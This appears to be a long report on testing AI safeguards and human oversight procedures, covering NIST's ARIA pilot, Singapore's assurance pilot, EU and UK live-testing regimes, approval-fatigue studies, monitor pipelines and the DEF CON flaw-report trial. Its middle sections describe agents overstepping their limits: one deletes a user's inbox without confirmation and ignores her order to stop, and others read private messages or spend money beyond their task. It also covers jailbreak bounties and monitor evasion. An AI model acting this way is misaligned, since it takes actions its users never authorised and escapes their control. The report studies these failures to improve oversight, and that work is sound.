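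Restricting access also puts OpenAI under pressure to widen it quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised broader access soon. According to Fortune (2026), the company also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. *Path to Astra* sets no numerical threshold for widening access, such as a maximum rate of false alarms or a minimum period without misuse. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a trial ended because it succeeded or because customers were impatient.

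### What a trial on live traffic misses

The people a safeguard is meant to stop may not turn up during the trial. If one user in 10,000 is a determined attacker, a random group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a group of trusted volunteers is even less likely to. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A longer trial helps detect rare accidents, but an attacker can wait until more people have access.

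Consent also limits the evidence. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. This respects users' choices but removes many of the settings in which mistakes could do serious harm, and attached files can contain prompt injections. Anthropic's pilot users agreed to take part, but the people whose emails the agent read had no such choice. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its customers asked for refunds and did not volunteer for an experiment. It should at least tell them it is trying a new system, limit who can read the logs and give anyone it refuses a quick way to reach a person.

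People also change their behaviour once a safeguard starts to act. During a shadow run, the filter only logs the requests it would block, so a customer who triggers it still gets an answer and leaves. After launch, the same customer may reword the request three times and trigger the filter each time, or give up and shop elsewhere. Fraudsters also get no refusals to learn from until the filter starts blocking. The shop can measure some of this by letting the filter block requests from a random 5% of customers while it only logs the rest. If the first group repeats more requests, abandons more orders or finds a new kind of fraud, the shop will know before the other 95% are affected.

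## Trials with ordinary users and working organisations

A shadow deployment shows which requests the shop's filter would have blocked, and a staged release shows how many customers gave up. Neither shows whether a customer left satisfied with a wrong answer or didn't notice that the agent had withheld something. Testers have to give the system to ordinary people, read the conversations and ask those people what they thought of them.

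*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot called ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven chatbots. Each chatbot had to do at least one of three everyday tasks. NIST chose tasks in which failures would be harmless but would resemble failures that could hurt people.

| Task | What the chatbot had to do | Danger it stands in for |
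|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after the episode the user has reached | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and tastes | Harmful bias and other failures to adapt to the user |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip with real places and workable routes | False information, stated confidently |

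The rules for each task covered both what the chatbot should tell the user and what it should withhold. NIST (2025) counts a guardrail violation if the chatbot releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. A TV chatbot therefore breaks the rules if it reveals a series' ending or refuses to discuss any series. This prevents a chatbot from looking safe simply by refusing to answer. But developers cannot tell from the number of violations alone whether to make the guardrail stricter or looser.

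### Three levels of test

The first level, model testing, used a short script of prompts. TV chatbots got three prompts about the sitcom *Friends*, including a request for the plot without spoilers beyond a particular episode in season four. Meal planners got eight prompts. The first asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, and later ones added a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for food as raw as possible.

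At the second level, red teamers tried to break the guardrails by getting the TV chatbot either to reveal a plot twist or to withhold harmless facts about the actors' other shows.

At the third level, field testers picked a series, a meal or a trip that interested them and used the chatbot until they felt they had what they needed. In a questionnaire, they then reported how helpful, accurate and complete they found the information, whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. A draft plan for the pilot, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), required the agency's research protections office to approve field tests before anyone enrolled.

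Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. In the judgements that NIST lists as calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 (18%). In the uncalibrated judgements, they found violations in 185 of the 630 with a yes-or-no answer (29%). In another 111, they couldn't determine whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Violations are evidently hard to judge even when the secret is a sitcom plot, and technical secrets are unlikely to make it easier.

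Some of the pilot's dialogues came from red teamers who were trying to cause violations, so the 18% is not the chance that an ordinary user will run into one. The figure also combines leaks with needless refusals. The shop has a separate pass mark for each kind of error, so it would need two counts.

### When the levels disagree

NIST has published example scores for three of the applications. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work properly and reliably.

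| | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The TV chatbot did best on scripted prompts and worst with ordinary users, so a company that had tested it only on the script would have been too optimistic. The testers' questionnaires suggest what went wrong. NIST converted their ratings to the same 0-to-10 scale, on which lower is better. The typical field tester gave the chatbot 5.00, the midpoint, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and 1.67 for accuracy. The typical tester also strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers. Yet the annotators who read the field-test conversations gave guardrail violations a risk score of 3.26.

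There are two plausible explanations. The testers may have read spoilers without recognising them, since someone who has never seen a series can't know which details matter. Or the chatbot may have withheld too much, which counts as a violation and would also explain why people found it accurate but incomplete. The developer should tighten the guardrail in the first case and loosen it in the second, but the published score doesn't show which explanation is right.

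The meal planner showed the opposite pattern, with 6.30 on the script and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible reasons in *Branching Out*. Users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the model may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal.

The detailed scores are evidence against the first reason. Expert annotators answered the same five questions about the scripted answers and the field-test conversations. Their scores averaged 6.30 for the script and 2.84 for the field test, so they also found much less wrong when ordinary people were using the chatbot. The remaining explanations are the model's handling of scripts, the choice of prompts, or chance, since Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples. The script is still useful because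 a meal planner that badly handles a request for raw hamburgers could make someone ill, even though few people ask for them.

### How NIST combines the scores

Greenberg and colleagues call the scoring system a measurement tree. Single answers from annotators and testers form the bottom of the tree. NIST first combines the answers to each question. It then averages the results from the annotators' questions into one score and combines those from the testers' questions into another. For the field testers it uses the median, which a few extreme answers can't shift much. The score for red teaming or field testing is the average of the annotators' score and the testers' score. Fixed prompts have only the annotators' score, because a single engineer usually ran the script. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels of testing.

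For the TV chatbot, the last two steps are:

field testing = (3.58 + 5.00) / 2 = 4.29

overall = max(2.29, 3.55, 4.29) = 4.29

Taking the highest score makes sense for a safety test, because a good result with ordinary users doesn't make up for a bad one under attack. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30 and made its poor performance on the script much easier to miss. But the highest of three uncertain scores is often just the one that chance raised the most, and the meal planner's 6.30 comes from the level with the least data.

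Seemingly minor choices also affect the result. The field testers' scores for the TV chatbot on the five questions that NIST used were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0. The median is 5.00 but the mean is 3.33. If NIST had used the mean at that step, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, the overall score would have fallen to 3.55, and red teaming rather than field testing would have looked like the chatbot's weakest area. Readers can do this calculation only because the whole tree is public, rather than just a single grade.

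NIST warns that comparing scores across the bottom row of the table is not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The travel planner may have the lowest score only because day trips to Baltimore are easy to plan. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty. They had questionnaires from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If none of 19 people encounters a particular failure, it could still affect up to about 15% of users, at 95% confidence. Schwartz and colleagues expected that later trials might involve several thousand people.

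The draft plan also barred participants from using the pilot in advertising or making claims about their performance. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme. That is sensible while the scoring is experimental, but it means a bad score has no formal consequences. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style trial, so other organisations can run their own trials and set pass marks for them.

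### Can a spoiler stand in for a dangerous secret?

Schwartz and colleagues wanted the TV task to represent, among other things, easier access to information about dangerous biological materials. They argue that a test can remove the dangerous subject but keep the actions people use to get information about it. If a user can coax a chatbot into revealing who dies in season five, a similar approach may work for dangerous information.

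The practical advantages are large. NIST could recruit members of the public without the ethics screening Anthropic used for its bounty. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* also describes a plan to release the dialogues after removing identifying details, which would be irresponsible with successful attacks on a weapons filter. The tasks are still similar in structure. A chatbot has to distinguish questions about season four from questions about season five, just as Anthropic's classifiers have to distinguish questions about mustard from questions about mustard gas. In both cases, the harmless question should get a full answer.

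The comparison is weaker on harm, because one sentence can spoil a series, whereas a novice trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers. A chatbot that reveals a secret in one of every ten conversations would be useless for preventing spoilers but might still seriously hinder the novice. The protections also differ, since companies train their models to refuse questions about weapons and add separate filters for them, but few would do the same for television plots. Whether a model gives away an ending therefore may not show how well it is protected against questions about weapons.

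Spoilers are therefore a reasonable stand-in for confidential facts, such as a customer's address or the details of an unannounced product, because a single leaked sentence does the damage in both cases, but they are a poor stand-in for weapons instructions. A developer could test this judgement by running several guardrails on both spoilers and weapons instructions, with vetted specialists handling the weapons tests. If the guardrails that leaked the most spoilers also leaked the most dangerous material, the cheap public spoiler test would be a useful first screen.

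### Outside testers in working organisations

NIST set the tasks for its pilot, whereas Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot began with applications that organisations were already using or planned to launch. Singapore's digital regulator and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025), more than 100 people from ten industries took part, and the findings and 17 case studies were published on 29 May.

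AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the ground rules for its trials. An outside firm had to do the testing, experiments nobody intended to launch were ineligible, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not just its language model. In a shop's application, for example, the model might apply the refund policy correctly while the order database supplies the wrong customer's receipt.

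The foundation gives two reasons why testing whole applications is harder. First, the seriousness of an error depends on the setting. An invented fact is a nuisance in a company's internal helpdesk but may be intolerable in a hospital, so testers can't reuse one application's pass mark for another. Second, each connection to a company's existing data and software is another place where something can go wrong.

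Human experts were also essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. This makes testing slow and expensive. The shop could pay a testing firm to generate thousands of refund requests, but someone who knows its policy would still have to say which refunds were wrong, and whether a particular mistake loses $5 or drives away a loyal customer.

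The pilot's rules confined it to technical testing and excluded checks on whether an organisation follows its procedures, so it did not set out to test whether an approver reads a request before approving it. One of its stated aims was to lay the foundations for a market in outside testing, which gives the organisers and the testing firms an interest in concluding that such testing is worth buying. The 17 organisations are also unlikely to be typical, because a company that agrees to let outsiders test its product probably takes more care than most.

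The AI Verify Foundation followed the pilot with a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. The kit, as described in *What's next?*, covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. It does not cover false refusals, so a company that tested only for those four risks could pass with a system that turns away many honest customers, which would count as a failure under NIST's two-sided definition.

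### Trials on the public under a regulator

A mistake with a refund is easy to correct, but a trial of AI in lending or recruitment could leave someone without a home or a job. The law may therefore require permission for such a trial, and a company may want a regulator's advice before starting one.

The EU's AI Act provides two routes for trials. One, under Article 57, is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under the supervision of a national authority. The authority gives guidance and writes a final report on what the company did and learned. If the company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

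Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions, on real people outside a regulatory sandbox. The company submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved in countries whose law allows this. A trial can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more.

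Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the trial does not harm the people involved.

Being able to reverse a decision is probably the most valuable of these protections, because it doesn't depend on the participant noticing a mistake. It is also the hardest to provide in full. A bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused, but the applicant may have lost the house by then.

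The Act originally required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies have more time to test before those duties apply, but in some countries they may wait another year for a sandbox.

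### Live testing in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, insurers and investment firms, offers a service called AI Live Testing to firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. It works with them alongside a technical partner, Advai (FCA, 2025). Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, which explored uses such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints. Retail Banker International (2026) lists eight more in the second group, including Barclays, Lloyds and UBS. Their projects include investment guidance, checks for money laundering and AI agents that make payments, and real customers take part.

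The demand for such a service came partly from firms that did not know when to stop testing. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses to the regulator's proposal. Many firms said that their prototypes worked technically but never reached customers, because of uncertainty about the rules and a shortage of skills. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether they needed 95%, and whether a system that matched the existing human process was ready for use. One firm said that AI was expected to be nearly perfect, even when it was already likely to do better than a person reasonably could.

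A regulator can't answer the question about 90% and 95% with one number. A system that sends 10% of complaints to the wrong department causes delays, while one that wrongly freezes 10% of salary payments leaves people unable to pay their rent. But a regulator that watches 15 firms face the same problem can compare the pass marks they choose and the harm that follows, which no single firm can do.

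Customers in these trials rely largely on the protections they already had. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the regulator does not propose new rules for AI. It holds firms responsible for their customers' outcomes under a general standard called the Consumer Duty, including when an AI tool provides the service. The duty does not give customers the specific right, found in the EU's rules for real-world tests, to be asked before a trial begins and to leave it at any time.

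Few results have been published so far. The FCA promised an evaluation report at the end of a process lasting about 12 months, and began working with the first group in October 2025. It says that the second group will finish testing by the end of 2026 and that an evaluation report will follow in the first quarter of 2027 (FCA, 2026).

In the meantime, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, which draws on the live tests, ordinary supervision and other work with firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 brief case studies in it. One firm that used AI to rewrite its replies to complaints first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms assumed that their AI's answers were clear without checking whether different groups of customers understood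 them. Some introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to report risks when they emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms released automated services to customers without enough testing.

These examples give firms useful things to check, but they aren't attributed to particular live tests, and summaries of them give no failure rates or customer numbers. To support decisions elsewhere, the 2027 report would need to state how many customers each trial involved, what went wrong, what the firm changed and which result would have stopped the launch. It should also include any trials that firms abandoned, because successful launches alone can't show whether a bad result ever prevented a launch.

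## Testing the procedures that people must carry out

Some staff in the FCA's case studies had no clear way to report risks, a problem that better software would not have fixed. Many safety proposals depend on someone approving an action, reading an alert or filing a report. A company can test whether people do these things, much as it tests a filter.

OpenAI published an early list of such proposals for AI agents in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, suggested seven practices and raised doubts about each:

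| Practice | What it involves | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking suitability | Test the agent on the task before relying on it | Rare errors add up over a long task, and nobody can foresee every real situation |
| Limits and approval | Forbid some actions and have the user approve others | Users may not understand what they are approving, or may have to decide too quickly |
| Safe default behaviour | The agent takes the least disruptive course and asks when unsure | Frequent questions annoy users and may touch on private matters |
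| Legible activity | Show the user the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions | The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning, and may be too long to read |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system checks the first | It costs money, threatens privacy, and may fall for the same malicious text |
| Attributability | An identifier links each agent to a responsible person | Criminals will forge identifiers, and the scheme could become a surveillance tool |
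| Interruptibility | The user can always shut the agent down | Stopping halfway may leave a mess, and some users won't or can't stop it |

Researchers have since tested several of these. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used a simulated retailer to check whether an agent suits its task, and outsiders have attacked Claude Code's Auto Mode, an automatic monitor. On legibility, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. People missed small but important errors when the screen listed an agent's steps with summaries in between. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. It hardly improved their accuracy, which a company would not have learned by only asking users whether they liked the display.

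Attributability is hard for one company to test alone, because it works only if banks, websites and other third parties demand the identifier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an accident in which interruptibility failed. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

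Approval is the most studied of these procedures. Shavit and colleagues worried that it could become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether minimum review times would help and how to measure whether human oversight was meaningful.

### Planting bad requests

Testers usually mix ordinary requests with planted ones that the approver should reject. They record how many planted requests the approver rejects, how many ordinary requests the approver approves, and how long each decision takes.

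All three measures are necessary. An approver could stop every planted request by rejecting everything, and one who spends a second on each request can't have read the order history, even if the other results are good. Review time is a poor target, though, because people can wait out a required minimum without reading the request.

The rate at which users approve an agent's permission prompts does not by itself show how carefully they review them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so 97% could even mean that users reject too many. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap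 is some evidence of this, but users may also reject a plan because they would do the job differently, and few people have such preferences about routine steps like listing the files in a folder.

To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Changing only the text on the screen is a good way to plant a request, because approving it does no damage.

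The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands that testers stopped got past Auto Mode, so adding a tester's check to every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make Auto Mode the default. It doesn't report how long the testers took or how many harmless commands they rejected. These objections make the 13.6% figure an unreliable estimate for real projects, but they would have to account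 for a very large difference before manual approval by typical users looked better than the classifier.

Auto Mode may not be an improvement for careful users. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The company also wrote that switching to Auto Mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

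Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. The planted commands are better evidence because the person and the classifier judged the same commands.

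### An agent that does too much

Yan's August 2026 study tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

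Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

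| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had to approve or reject every action spent about eight seconds on each and stopped roughly six in ten of the excessive ones. They also let 94% of the necessary actions go ahead, so they were not refusing at random.

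Surprisingly, the third group, people who had written their own rules, blocked the fewest excessive actions, mostly because they approved them when asked. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the system was already protecting them, but the study didn't test that explanation. Some of the group also joined after random assignment had ended, because Yan needed more participants for it.

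This result matters for the shop because only a test with approvers can show whether approval rules make them more careful. A manager who designs sensible rules may otherwise assume that they do.

Users would not always mind an excessive action. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. If Yan had counted only the actions that nearly everyone would object to, their results would have looked better. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately. Testers should therefore plant requests that clearly break a written rule, and keep borderline cases for a separate study of whether the rule is clear.

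Seven bad actions in 18 is also a far higher rate than most approvers see, and people who encounter something suspicious every minute have a reason to keep looking. In Anthropic's study, each tester encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, and most testers missed it. This difference in frequency may partly explain why the detection rates are so far apart, though the commands, people and tasks also differed.

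### Experts miss planted errors too

Even experts can miss many of an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in the ratings and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also rarely changed their own ratings after spotting a problem. Testers should therefore check both whether an approver notices a bad request and what the approver does about it.

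In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people overlook errors by watching 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden faults while feeling very confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem or saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews, one user said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

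A test should therefore include some bad requests that look normal. If the shop plants only refund requests with missing receipts, its approvers can pass by checking only whether there is a receipt. It should also plant a few requests with a valid receipt for something the customer has already returned.

The shop's approvers pass if they reject at least 45 of 50 planted requests. If they reject exactly 45, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 78% to 97%. The shop can narrow that range by planting a few requests every week and combining the results. The weekly tests would also show whether the approvers become less attentive after the trial.

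### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve a long series of requests tend to pay less attention to each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates this with two guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. All 500 referrals draw on the same limited attention, so the second guard may not be safer, although most people would say it is.

The figures in this shop example are invented. On a busy day, ten of 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent, and one approver has 400 minutes to handle the requests that the software refers.

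- A narrow rule refers the 40 most suspicious requests, including eight of the frauds. The approver has ten minutes for each, catches 90% of the frauds, and stops 7.2 on average.
- A broad rule refers 400 requests, including all ten frauds. The approver has one minute for each, catches 40%, and stops four.

The broad rule would be better only if the approver still caught more than 72% of the frauds when spending one minute on each request. To find out, the shop would have to plant test requests at both workloads. *Oversight Has a Capacity* used models of reviewers instead of testing people, so its results can't establish that rate either.

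In Yan's study, participants who got ten prompts instead of 18 spent longer on each, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but did not block more of the excessive actions. Fatigue had probably not set in after so few prompts; the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study came after at least 50.

Tired approvers can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off all permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on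 the files. Testers can't see how often people switch prompts off if every participant has to answer every prompt, so they should let some participants change the settings and count how many do.

At the largest AI companies, people never see most agent activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a November proposal, says that Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, which it estimates is less than 0.01% of the total. AI monitors do most of the checking and refer suspicious activity to human reviewers, but they don't cover everything. The paper proposes that companies plant flaws at the start of this process and report the share that remains undetected at the end. If the monitors refer 80% of the planted flaws and reviewers recognise half of those, 60% go undetected, whereas testing the reviewers alone would show a miss rate of 50%.

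The proposal also includes measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a repair. Measuring each step separately shows where the delay is. For example, a faster monitor won't help much if alerts wait three days for human review.

### Two hundred flaw reports in two days

A reporting procedure can fail because nobody reports anything or because too many reports arrive to handle. The hacker conference DEF CON tested the second possibility in August 2024, a year after its large red-teaming exercise. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial from the perspective of the people who judged the reports.

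The target was OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter that screens for harmful requests and answers. In the documentation, the organisers deliberately overstated what the model could do. Participants who found behaviour that contradicted the documentation could file a "flaw report" with evidence. A panel from the model's safety programme judged whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it really contradicted the documentation, and then decided whether the documentation had to change.

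Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The process ran into trouble in several places:

- **Evidence.** Most participants came from computer security, where one working attack proves that a weakness exists. A language model gives varying answers, so one bad answer may be no more than its known error rate. The panel wanted proof of a pattern and sent most reports back at the first check.
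- **Payment.** To keep people interested, the panel added a $50 prize for a single striking example, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could then mass-produce $50 jailbreaks. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks.
- **The system under test.** While processing reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard had a more permissive setup than it expected. When the filter detected something harmful, it asked OLMo to try again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Some of the reported flaws came from this arrangement.
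- **Expertise.** Judging a report might require knowledge of law or chemistry, or of what is taboo in another country. The panel had suitable experts nearby, but a company with a wider public might not.
- **Software.** The organisers had three months to prepare and joined four separate programs together. Participants had no simple way to label the model's answers as safe or unsafe, and the panel ended up running a help desk.

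The software usefully recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the model had behaved properly. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

The trial also led the panel to change OLMo's documentation. A policy researcher noticed that it implied the model could give legal advice, and showed that the advice was sometimes wrong or invented, so the panel ruled out that use. The panel had also rejected a security engineer's single jailbreaks, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies aim for systematic flaws but still recognise single examples in some way, and limit how many they accept.

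These lessons come from people who helped run the event and are about receiving reports, so they provide little evidence about whether an employee would make one. The participants wanted prizes and had nothing to fear from the Allen Institute, but a support worker who reports a dangerous answer may be admitting that they sent it to a customer. The shop could test whether its support workers would report such answers by planting a few alarming ones in their queues, blocking those answers from reaching customers, and counting how many workers report them the same day. It should promise beforehand that nobody will be punished for missing one, because otherwise the test will mainly measure how afraid its staff are.

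### Changing one rule and nothing else

A shop that adds a second approver, rewrites its policy and installs a new model in the same month can't tell which change reduced its losses. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) proposes testing rules by changing only one at a time and keeping the AI agents, their goals and the task the same. Any difference in the results beyond chance must then come from that rule.

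Chen demonstrates the method with a simple game for three AI agents. Each agent has some resources and decides how much to put into a common fund. The remaining agents survive if the fund reaches a target within three rounds; otherwise, they are all eliminated. The rule under test determines what happens when an earlier round fails. One version eliminates nobody until the end. Others eliminate an agent at random, by vote, or because it has the least or most resources left. Elimination represents losses that a real system might impose, such as shutting an agent down or cutting its budget.

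In one setting, the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach it together, without the poorest. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest agent, they can also contribute nothing in the first round and let that agent be eliminated.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets. Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating nobody until the end was the safest rule for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. The models also differed in whether eliminating the poorest or the richest was safer. With Gemini 3 Pro, eliminating the poorest led to the loss of 48% of agents, and eliminating the richest led to the loss of 9%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 46% and 58%. An organisation that replaces its model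 may therefore need to test its rules again, even if the new model is better on its own.

Whether the agents were told the rule also mattered. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when Chen told the agents that the poorest would be eliminated. When Chen removed that sentence but kept the rule, the figure fell to 22%. Over three rounds, it was 65% even without the sentence, because the agents could work out the rule from who had been eliminated. Hiding a rule is therefore weak protection when everyone can see its effects.

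The game is much simpler than any workplace. The agents can't talk to each other or form alliances, and elimination is the only kind of loss. The results apply only to the seven models tested, and Chen recommends repeating the procedure for each real system instead of relying on the game's numbers. Most importantly, the game includes no people, so it can't show how a rule about blame would affect an approver who needs the job and has a difficult manager.

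The method could be used with people. The shop might keep the same agent, screen and workload, and randomly choose which approvers must type a one-line reason for each approval. If those approvers catch more of the planted requests than the others do, the new rule is the likely cause. Yan's study is similar, but it compares whole permission systems that differ in several ways, so it can't show which feature made the difference.

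### Rehearsing an incident around a table

Some procedures are needed so rarely that a company can't wait for ordinary use to test them. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency meet while a facilitator describes an invented incident in stages. They say what they would do, whom they would call and who has the authority to decide, and an observer notes where the plan fails.

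In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran an exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. The agency held a second one that September and used both exercises to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about AI incidents.

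An exercise of this kind can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to warn customers, or that nobody knows who may shut a system down. It is a poor test of how well people would perform in a real incident. The facilitator announces the incident, so nobody has to notice it among thousands of routine alerts. Participants can say "we would revoke the agent's access" in a few seconds, even if the switch doesn't work or the person with the password is unavailable. A single discussion also doesn't give a failure rate.

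The shop could follow its own discussion with a drill. One evening, without warning the night staff, a manager triggers a harmless false alarm and times how long they take to stop the agent. The shop can also check for the half-finished tasks that worry Shavit and colleagues by counting the refunds the agent had approved but not yet paid.

### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

Governments can skip the trial as well. In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city consulted the public on detailed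 rules, but did not try the procedure with a small group of employers before it began enforcement in July 2023.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

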